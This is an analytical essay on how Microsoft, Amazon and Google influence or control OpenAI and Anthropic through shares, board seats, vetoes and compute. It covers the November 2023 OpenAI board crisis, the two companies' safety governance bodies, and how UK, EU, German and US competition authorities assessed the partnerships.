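A platform company controls a developer if it can determine the developer's decisions. This is more than market influence, since a platform company can push down a developer's prices without having any say in how the developer is run. In September 2020, after Microsoft took an exclusive licence to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". According to meeting notes examined by GeekWire, Microsoft executives discussed the perception that their company was "effectively owning" OpenAI the next month. Microsoft had no vote in choosing OpenAI's directors at the time.

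### Five routes to control

One company can gain control over another in at least five ways. It can own shares that give it a vote in electing directors. It can have its own people on the board. It can have a contractual right to veto certain decisions, or to be told about them early and comment. It can hold enough rights to the technology to continue without the other company, so that a dispute would do it less harm. And it can threaten to withhold something the other company can't do without, such as money, compute or staff.

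These routes differ in how much they cover, because no contract can list every decision a developer will face. An agreement might fix the price of compute but not cover whether OpenAI may hold a model back for three months of extra testing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in a 1986 article on the costs and benefits of ownership, called the right to make decisions the contract leaves out residual control. In their theory, a contract assigns specific rights, and the owner of an asset decides everything else about its use. In most companies, shareholders have residual control and exercise it through the board they elect. A veto is only a specific right, so its holder can block listed decisions but can't initiate any and has no say over unlisted ones.

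Suppose the three-month delay is worth 3 to OpenAI and costs Microsoft 5. If OpenAI has residual control, Microsoft can pay it 4 to release on time, and both end up 1 better off than with the delay. If Microsoft has residual control, the model still comes out on time, but OpenAI gets no payment. Grossman and Hart argued that each side foresees this and invests less in the relationship if the other side will have that control.

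The example assumes that OpenAI will accept payment to give up the delay. An organisation that has to put safety ahead of income can't do that when the delay is for safety, so in those cases the release date itself may depend on who has residual control.

### Shares and board seats

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI's commercial company, although Microsoft owns slightly more of the company. The Foundation holds this power through a special class of shares, Class N, under a memorandum of understanding that it signed with the California Attorney General (2025). Microsoft's stake was roughly 27% in October 2025, worth about $135 billion, according to OpenAI, and *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) puts the Foundation's at 26%. At an ordinary company, a shareholder with a stake that large could expect to influence who sits on the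 board, but Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, said in a deposition that Microsoft had "zero voting rights". The memorandum does not use the word "sole" for the Foundation's power to remove directors, so other shareholders may have some say in removals.

FTC staff cited press reports that Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) supports this. It describes Class N shares, unrelated to OpenAI's Class N, which carry no votes except where the law requires them and are held mainly by "strategic business partners". When a holder sells these shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to ordinary shares with one vote each. If Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, an unaffiliated buyer would therefore generally gain voting rights that the two companies lack.

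A majority on the board comes closest to residual control, since directors can vote on matters that no contract covers. A single director has only one vote but learns the company's plans. Reid Hoffman, a technology investor, sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for over three years, according to the FTC staff report. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023. Directors must serve the company whose board they sit on, so Hoffman could not properly have voted at OpenAI on Microsoft's instructions, but he knew both companies' plans.

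Microsoft later had an observer on OpenAI's board who could attend meetings but not vote. It gave up that seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. A spokesperson said Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI, which would hold regular meetings with its stakeholders. Giving up the seat therefore did not change Microsoft's voting power and may not have reduced its access to information much.

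### Vetoes and consultation rights

Microsoft's most useful formal power came from the size of its first investment. According to an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, certain "Major Decisions" needed the approval of a majority of the investors in OpenAI's new subsidiary, weighted by how much each had contributed. They included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the money, so nobody could form a majority without it. Piedmont Exedra reported that Nadella described in court a right to take part in major decisions affecting Microsoft's commercial use of the technology. Neither account mentions the dismissal of a chief executive or the safety standard a model has to meet.

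The veto became valuable in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI converting the subsidiary by the end of the year. Wetter testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered the conversion, so OpenAI could not get SoftBank's money until Microsoft agreed.

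Microsoft's veto did not let it choose OpenAI's new structure, but it could demand terms in return for its consent, which gave it a strong position in bargaining over its stake. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. The companies settled on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, before dilution by new investment. Their October 2025 announcement does not mention the approval rights, and it is unclear whether those rights survived.

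Consultation rights are weaker. FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Staff noted that companies had used these rights to different extents. Advance notice can still matter a good deal, because a board is easier to dissuade before it has announced a decision.

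### Carrying on alone, and withholding money

In November 2023 Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation", as well as the people, the compute and the data. Such rights reduce what Microsoft would lose in a break with OpenAI, and so make it more believable that Microsoft would risk one, but they do not let Microsoft decide anything at OpenAI. Nadella had an incentive to sound confident during OpenAI's crisis, and many of the people best able to build the next model still worked there. As far as outsiders know, Amazon and Google host Claude without any comparable right to develop it further.

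A partner can also influence a developer by attaching conditions to future funding. Mira Murati, OpenAI's vice president of applied AI and partnerships in 2022, testified that the goal people at the company cited most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI needed to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment of up to $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales operation and its business with large organisations. This is good evidence that Microsoft affected what OpenAI worked on without a vote or a veto, but it comes from Murati's notes of what Altman told people, and Altman may have wanted the revenue for his own reasons. OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft's compute left it open to the same kind of pressure.

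### The crisis of November 2023

The nonprofit's board formally controlled OpenAI, but managers did not always keep it informed. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 from screenshots on social media.

A year later the board used its power to dismiss Altman. On the evening of Thursday 16 November 2023 the directors told Murati, then chief technology officer, of their decision and that they would make her interim chief executive. The four who voted for this were Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They relied partly on a report in which Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. They told Altman at noon on Friday. Microsoft's only warning was a phone call from Murati to Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes earlier.

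In its public statement, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid". Greg Brockman, whom the directors had removed from the board, and Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, resigned the same day. That weekend, Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers to create a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, including compensation for the unvested shares employees would lose. On Sunday Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, replaced Murati, and Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according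 to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*.

On Tuesday Altman discussed candidates for a new board by text with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Altman asked whether one person would be acceptable, and Nadella answered "No". Scott gave a candidate a "Strong strong no". Smith thought it "too risky" to let Altman's future depend on Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman said he would accept Summers and asked whether the others could live with it. That night OpenAI announced Altman's return and a new board of Summers, D'Angelo and Bret Taylor.

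### Testing the claim that Microsoft controls OpenAI

People who say that Microsoft controls OpenAI often have these five days in mind. To get from the events to the claim, they need four premises:

1. Microsoft had the means to overcome OpenAI's board.
2. Microsoft wanted Altman back and used those means to get him.
3. The board would not have reversed itself without Microsoft.
4. Microsoft can do in ordinary times what it did in the crisis.

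Microsoft's formal rights were little use when OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive. It had no director, no vote and no time to object, and its known vetoes did not cover appointments to that post. The dismissal is evidence that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, since the directors removed the person their largest investor most relied on without consulting it. Microsoft's influence came from having the money to employ almost everyone at OpenAI, and the compute and licence to put them to work.

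Microsoft also used that strength when it created a subsidiary over a weekend and vetted candidates for the board. Nadella testified that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing" and that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor. Protecting Microsoft's investment and bringing back Altman called for the same actions, so the two motives cannot be distinguished from the messages. Microsoft did not get everything it asked for, as Summers joined the board despite Smith's objection.

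The third premise is the weakest, because the employees' loyalty and financial interests may have been enough to decide the outcome. On Friday night, before Microsoft had offered them anything, employees were already promising to resign. They also stood to lose a lot of money, roughly $32 million each if Microsoft's estimate of $25 billion is divided equally among the 770 employees. That average is imprecise because the estimate also included pay and some people held far more than others. Sutskever, who changed his vote, testified that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. He could have had the same fear whichever company the staff were leaving for.

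Without Microsoft's offer, employees who resigned would have lost their unvested shares and had to look for other jobs. Microsoft promised to make up the loss, which gave the directors much more reason to believe that people would leave. Most likely, the employees' threat to resign decided the matter, and Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. Microsoft could not have succeeded if the employees had chosen to stay, but the employees might have succeeded without Microsoft because other companies would have been glad to hire them, as Nadella feared.

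The claim has even less support when extended to ordinary times. The 2022 revenue target shows that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI's priorities. But six days after the restructuring closed in October 2025, OpenAI signed a $38 billion computing contract with Amazon, Microsoft's largest rival in cloud services. A company under Microsoft's control would probably not have signed it.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that Microsoft could block changes to OpenAI's structure, at least until October 2025, and that in November 2023 it helped employees overturn a decision the board was entitled to make. Competition law has its own tests of control.

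An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal, so the crisis is also not a clear case of investors overriding a safety decision. Sutskever's report included complaints about both trust and safety. But even if the directors had acted purely on safety grounds, they would have faced the same employees, holding the same shares.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

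OpenAI has since tried to protect some safety decisions more firmly. In 2024 it announced that it was making its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee, with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The 2025 restructuring could have weakened that arrangement. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to oppose the restructuring, relying on commitments OpenAI made in the memorandum.

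Under those commitments, the committee is part of the Foundation, not the commercial company, and effectively has a right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A director who followed that rule could not accept the payment of 4 in the earlier example.

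The committee's members come from the Foundation's board, so Microsoft and other investors have no part in choosing them. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend the commercial board's meetings but may not join it. Fortune (2025) reported that the other three members sat on both boards in November 2025. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

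OpenAI also promised that within a year one more of the Foundation's current directors would serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board and the committee, and became a non-voting observer on the commercial board. Because the promise concerned a "current" director, his appointment may not fulfil it. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

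Outsiders don't know whether the committee has ever stopped a release. Kolter declined to say in 2025 because its proceedings are confidential. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model over concerns its researchers had raised, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Under OpenAI's published procedure, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe to release. Management could therefore have delayed the model without an order from the committee.

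The Foundation must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, or the loss of its right to appoint directors. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine such a plan, but the memorandum gives him no veto, so he would probably have to go to court to stop it. The Foundation's board can also give up the Foundation's Class N shares, and with them its control of the company.

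Microsoft did not sign the memorandum. The committee oversees OpenAI and the companies it controls, while Microsoft has its own licence to the models and their weights. If the committee halted a release, the unpublished contract would determine whether Microsoft also had to withhold the model.

The committee can act on problems only if it hears about them. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, appealed to the committee for that reason. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They were not neutral, but if they were right, the committee still has its powers but less information to act on.

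### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds Class T shares that let it elect and remove certain directors. The Trust has places for five trustees, with arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In the original design, the Trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It now has four of the seven board seats.

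Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, though Anthropic's founders helped select the first ones. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported the newest appointment in October. Stubbs joined Neil Shah, a global health specialist who chairs the Trust; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. One seat was vacant after his appointment.

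*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the Trust can stop company decisions, though it appears to do so only through its directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of Anthropic's charter before the company went public, found that Anthropic had to notify the Trust before some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which would give the Trust's directors time to oppose them. But Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to bring the release of a dangerous model to the board. The trustees could dismiss directors who had allowed such a release, but by then the model might already be public.

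The Trust has also not always had its majority of four seats out of seven on the board. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors it had elected, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still vacant in late October. That left the Trust with three of the six remaining directors. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally break a tie.

Even with the seat filled, the Trust cannot freely choose all four directors. For one designated seat, the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's candidate and put the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The committee can do the same if the Trust tries to remove that director without cause. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is to sit on the committee. If managers and employees both opposed the trustees, they could therefore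 limit the Trust to three reliable seats, one short of a majority.

Anthropic's seven founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The Trust and the founders together can fill every board seat, so no platform company can choose a director. Christopher Liddell, whom the Trust appears to have chosen, was once Microsoft's chief financial officer, but that gives Microsoft no right to instruct him.

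It is less certain whether investors can get rid of the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything they disliked. The charter suggests otherwise, because nobody can convert the Class T shares without the Trust's consent, and loops inferred that any power to dissolve the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October 2026. The founders' votes may have changed this. If dissolving the Trust takes a supermajority of ordinary votes, investors can no longer reach it unless the founders join them.

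The Trust has appointed directors, including Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. It is not known to have removed a director to stop something Anthropic wanted to do.

### Should investors be able to remove the guardians?

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think it is better if investors can abolish the Trust. In a paper that Gioino describes, they compare the Trust with the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed that these directors could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts, lawsuits and a large fall in its market value, Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell in Israel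 and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later separated its ice cream business from the rest of the company.

Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when directors who thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe company lost their seats and he ended up in charge. He argues that guardians whom investors can remove will anticipate a backlash and avoid going too far. He expects OpenAI's present directors to behave moderately for now, but does not think the new structure constrains them any more than the old one did in 2023.

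A company most needs a guardian for decisions that would cost investors a lot of money. Investors would probably tolerate delaying a model by a week, which costs them little. Withholding a model that would earn tens of billions of dollars would give them the strongest reason to remove whoever was responsible. If Fried is right about how guardians behave, the trustees would anticipate this and might allow the model's release.

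He would reply that a guardian with no such check may get its way on a decision but then lose control of the company, as the Ben & Jerry's directors did. But he is reasoning from only three companies, and at Anthropic the power to remove the guardians is untested. Guardians can also face pressure from employees. In 2023, Microsoft and the other investors had no right to dismiss OpenAI's directors, but the directors gave way because their employees were about to leave.

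## When competition law treats a partnership as control

Competition authorities have more power over a merger than over an ordinary contract. They can review a merger for the harm it is likely to do, and block it or attach conditions. If two companies stay separate, an authority generally has to show that a particular agreement restricts competition or that a dominant company has abused its position, which can take years. Microsoft, Amazon and Google invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic without buying either of them. Before authorities could use merger law, they had to decide whether these investors had gained control of the two developers.

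### The tests

| Test | Where it applies | What the investor must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling interest | UK | Outvote the other shareholders, normally with more than half the votes |
| De facto control | UK | Determine the company's policy without a majority of votes |
| Material influence | UK | Affect the company's policy significantly, for example by blocking proposals |
| Decisive influence | EU | Determine or block strategic commercial decisions, on a lasting basis |
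| Competitively significant influence | Germany | Influence how the company competes, through ties that fall short of control |

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applies the three British tests. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) defines "policy" in these tests as how a company behaves in the marketplace, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial objectives. If Microsoft could stop OpenAI from selling its models through Google's cloud, for example, that would point to material influence, and if it could also decide where OpenAI sells them instead, that would point to de facto control. The CMA sees no "bright line" between the two and looks at the whole relationship, including any dependence that lets a supplier or lender steer the company.

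In the EU, a veto can give an investor decisive influence, but only if it covers matters such as the budget, the business plan or the appointment of senior managers. Vetoes that only protect a minority investor's money, such as those over a merger or winding up the company, do not count. Microsoft's known vetoes at OpenAI were mostly protective.

In 2024 the CMA could review a partnership as a merger only if the investor had influence over the company receiving the investment, and either that company had a UK turnover above £70 million or the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA has four months to refer a completed merger for an in-depth investigation, counted from the deal or from the time the important facts became known, whichever is later. It can treat a move from a lower level of control to a higher one as a new merger.

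### Microsoft and OpenAI in Britain

The CMA did not investigate Microsoft's first investment in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. By the time ChatGPT made OpenAI important, the four-month deadline had long passed. The CMA believed that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, so it could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. Microsoft's role in Sam Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023 gave the CMA reason to suspect this, and it began looking into the partnership less than three weeks later.

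Microsoft accepted during the investigation that it had held material influence since 2019. The admission did Microsoft little harm, because the CMA could no longer act on that level of influence and had to find the higher one. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither level of influence. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. By then OpenAI was seeking new terms from Microsoft, so it had an interest in making Microsoft look powerful, whereas earlier it had an interest in looking independent.

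The CMA weighed three possible sources of control. On investment and governance, it found that Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. The 2019 and 2021 agreements also gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit. Microsoft never used this right, and the 2023 agreements dropped it, but it made Microsoft's formal position in the early years stronger than its lack of votes suggests. But in October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from several investors, which made it less dependent on Microsoft's money. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was influential in the November 2023 crisis but did not drive it, and that its part in choosing the new directors was not decisive.

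Microsoft could also put pressure on OpenAI as its exclusive supplier of compute. The CMA found that Microsoft's use of this position had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies on other clouds. Microsoft relaxed the exclusivity in January 2025, but kept a right of first refusal over new capacity and remained the exclusive supplier for OpenAI's API, the service that connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models. Subject to those terms, OpenAI could now get compute elsewhere, including through Stargate, a new company that planned to invest an initial $100 billion in AI infrastructure.

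The third source was Microsoft's licence and its right to consent to some of OpenAI's commercial activities. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. That company apparently built its own product on OpenAI's API instead. The CMA also found cases where OpenAI acted independently of Microsoft. In August 2023, for example, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft said directly targeted its business customers.

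In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" but lacked the power to determine OpenAI's commercial policy. The CMA therefore found no change of control, so there was no merger to review. It did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition, and said that closing the case did not mean there were no concerns.

In reaching its decision, the CMA relied particularly on changes to the compute agreement that Microsoft had announced only six weeks earlier. According to *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, the investigation took 15 months even though it was mainly about jurisdiction, and the partnership changed during that time. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* shows that the formal inquiry began on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day, so almost all the work was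 done before any statutory deadline began to run. A long review gives companies time to loosen the terms that worry the authority. That may be good for competition, but it leaves open whether Microsoft had de facto control earlier, for example in mid-2024.

TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported critics' suspicion that government pressure to favour economic growth had influenced the outcome. In January 2025 ministers had replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. The suspicion is hard to test because, at the companies' request, the published decision omits much of the evidence on consent rights and compute. The published reasons could support the result without political pressure, since OpenAI had found other investors and other sources of compute.

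### The two Anthropic decisions

The CMA reached the same outcome on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024, but for different reasons.

Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic through notes that could convert into nonvoting shares. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) says that Amazon was also Anthropic's main cloud provider, could use Claude in its own services, and could advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* adds, as the full version does not, that Anthropic had to notify Amazon first of any possible change of control so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. This right might discourage a rival from spending time and money on a bid that Amazon could top, though it gave Amazon no power to stop a sale.

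The CMA never decided whether all this amounted to material influence, because the deal met neither threshold for jurisdiction. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the CMA tried various definitions of the product or service but found none under which the two companies together supplied 25%. Press reports that the CMA "cleared" the deal therefore overstate what it found. Amazon's statement, quoted in The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*, more accurately welcomed the CMA's "lack of jurisdiction".

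Anthropic would probably meet the turnover test today, even though the government raised the threshold to £100 million in January 2025. Its worldwide revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and if only 1% of that came from British customers, it would have passed the new threshold in that quarter alone. Since January 2025, the CMA has also been able to review some deals in which only the larger company has a big share of a UK market. But the CMA would still need a recent transaction that gave Amazon influence it did not already have.

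In Google's case, the CMA did decide whether the partnership gave it influence over Anthropic. *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) records that Google held nonvoting shares and had no seat on the board. A side letter first signed in October 2022 let Google consult with and advise management on significant business issues. The CMA learned of the letter in April 2024 through its Amazon inquiry. Other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic bought compute from both Amazon and Google, sold its models through several channels and raised money from a range of investors. The companies' internal documents showed a lot of contact, mostly technical, and the CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google when setting its commercial policy.

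In November 2024, the CMA concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. That conclusion does not apply to Amazon, which supplied more of Anthropic's compute. It also predates the much larger commitments that Google and Anthropic now have to each other.

The size of an investment is a poor guide to whether the CMA will treat a partnership as a merger. Microsoft invested over $13 billion in OpenAI without acquiring a new level of control. In March 2024, it hired most of the team at Inflection, a much smaller developer, and licensed its technology without buying the company. Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* explains that the CMA treated this as a merger because the core team had moved to Microsoft with its know-how and Microsoft had access to the intellectual property. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection's presence in Britain was limited.

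### The European and German conclusions

The European Commission examined Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in the first half of 2024. In June, Margrethe Vestager, then the commissioner for competition, announced that Microsoft had not acquired control on a lasting basis, so the EU's merger rules did not apply. The Commission looked at much the same events as the CMA but applied a higher threshold than material influence. It then asked the companies about their exclusivity terms, which it could examine under the rules on agreements and dominance without having to show control. No formal case on those terms appears to have followed, and Microsoft gave up much of its exclusivity in April 2026.

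Germany's Federal Cartel Office announced its findings on Microsoft's investments in OpenAI on 15 November 2023, two days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. It found signs that the investments had given Microsoft a competitively significant influence over OpenAI. But German merger control also required OpenAI to have substantial operations in Germany, which it did not have when Microsoft first invested. The office said it might look again if Microsoft increased its influence.

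When Microsoft first gained influence over OpenAI, OpenAI was too small in Germany and Britain to justify a review in either country. By the time it was large enough, Microsoft's influence was no longer new. An authority that relies on merger law can therefore miss a partnership that starts while the developer is small and becomes important later, even if the authority applies a low threshold for influence.

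### Where the American cases stand

American law has no equivalent of these levels of control. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits buying any part of a company's shares if doing so may substantially lessen competition, although it exempts shares held solely as an investment. The rules that require companies to notify the government of deals in advance are narrower and generally exempt nonvoting shares. A company can therefore make a very large nonvoting investment that the government could challenge but may not hear about beforehand.

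**The Federal Trade Commission (FTC).** All five commissioners voted in January 2025 to let staff publish their report on the partnerships, but they disagreed about what it showed. FTC chair Lina Khan said in the agency's press release that such partnerships can "create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs", and reveal information that undermines fair competition. Commissioner Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the facts but objected to the part of the report on possible effects on competition. He thought the study was too quick and too narrow to support broad conclusions, and he advised readers to skip that part or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined his statement.

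Ferguson was right that the report could not establish harm. But the part he rejected also includes evidence from the companies' own files. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing power. As FTC staff noted, it is unclear whether this changed later, and the general shortage of chips may explain the problem better than the partnerships do.

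The commissioners also disagreed less than the dissent suggests. Ferguson wrote that the FTC must make sure the largest technology companies "do not control AI innovators" as a way to blunt competition. He became chair three days after publishing his statement. The study is finished and placed no obligations on the companies, and the FTC does not appear to have followed it with a complaint against any of the three partnerships by late 2026.

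In August 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. That November the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its investments in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department was concerned that AI products might become rivals to Google's search engine, and argued that Google should not own part of them. It did not argue that Google controlled Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would harm its value and its ability to raise money.

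In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, citing a risk of unintended consequences for a developing industry, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Judge Amit Mehta's remedies, ordered in September 2025, did not require Google to sell its stake in Anthropic. Google still held the stake when Anthropic went public in November 2026.

In October 2025, a group of ChatGPT Plus subscribers filed a proposed class action against Microsoft in California. Their complaint, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), alleges that Microsoft used its exclusive right to supply compute to restrict a competitor's output. As a result, they say, ChatGPT's price per token reached 100 to 200 times that of competitors during a price war in February 2025. They asked for triple damages and for Microsoft to sell or separate its generative AI business, according to Mealey's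 *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (2025).

To succeed on this theory, the subscribers would have to show that the contract left OpenAI short of compute, that OpenAI would otherwise have bought more elsewhere, and that it would have passed the benefit on to them. A comparison with competitors' prices doesn't show this, because competitors may have had cheaper models or been selling at a loss. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month both before and after Microsoft relaxed its exclusivity in January 2025. The subscribers could still argue that more compute would have given them a better service for the same money.

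At a hearing in April 2026, Microsoft asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to dismiss the case or send it to arbitration, calling the alleged injury indirect and speculative (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). The judge later refused to order arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Some of the case apparently continues, but without the claim that would have tested whether compute exclusivity broke competition law.

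### Are these deals takeovers in substance?

The law professors Mark Lemley and Matthew Wansley think the largest technology companies can neutralise a new rival without buying it. In *Coopting Disruption*, they describe how these companies look for technologies that might displace them, invest in the start-ups developing those technologies, decide which start-ups get the data and computing they need, and lobby for rules that smaller companies find hard to meet. If a start-up still becomes a threat, the large companies buy it. AI is one of the article's main examples. On this view, authorities that wait for a takeover will act too late, because the investor may already have much of what a takeover would give it.

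An example shows why an established company might want this. Suppose it earns 10 a year without a serious rival. If a start-up becomes one, the established company earns 5 and the start-up earns 3. Their combined profit falls from 10 to 8, and customers gain from lower prices. Now suppose the established company instead invests in the start-up on terms that keep the start-up out of the most competitive products. The established company earns 8 and pays the start-up 1.5, which leaves it with 6.5. The start-up earns 2 of its own, for a total of 3.5. Both companies earn more than they would as rivals, but customers lose the lower prices.

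The example depends on the start-up's success taking business away from its investor. If a better OpenAI model adds more to Microsoft's cloud sales than it takes from its other sales, Microsoft has a reason to help OpenAI grow. Both effects are present in these partnerships, and the balance probably differs by product. In 2023, OpenAI abandoned a collaboration with a competitor of Microsoft, which is the kind of event Lemley and Wansley would expect. But this is one case, and the public record does not establish why the collaboration failed.

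The case for the partnerships depends on what would have happened without them. Amazon told The Independent that its investment was "helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI". The FTC has said that partnerships can be preferable to mergers. If OpenAI had found no partner in 2019, it might have stayed a small research laboratory or sold itself outright, as DeepMind did to Google in 2014. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic now compete with the companies that funded them, and Anthropic has its own public shareholders. Each new investor and cloud supplier has made control in the strict sense less likely.

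Investors' terms can do harm even if the developer survives. For competition, it matters whether OpenAI could have got similar money and compute with fewer restrictions. In 2019 few companies could have offered both, so OpenAI may have had to accept Microsoft's terms. By late 2024 it was raising money from several investors and negotiating for outside compute, which made the terms still in force much harder to justify on those grounds. The evidence supports Lemley and Wansley's account of how an investor can steer a start-up more than it supports the stronger claim that Microsoft had in effect taken over OpenAI.

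### Safety decisions that a merger test leaves out

None of these tests requires a regulator to establish who decides whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research and training, safety work, and commercial products. The CMA recorded this claim but did not have to determine whether Microsoft influenced safety work in particular. The high degree of influence it found was over OpenAI's commercial policy.

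Commercial and safety decisions often overlap. Suppose Microsoft pressed OpenAI to release a model in time for a new version of its office software, and OpenAI cut a month of testing to do so. A competition authority could count this as influence over OpenAI's policy. It would then ask whether the arrangement harmed competition, for instance by denying rivals access to the model. The reduced testing would not by itself be a reason to intervene.

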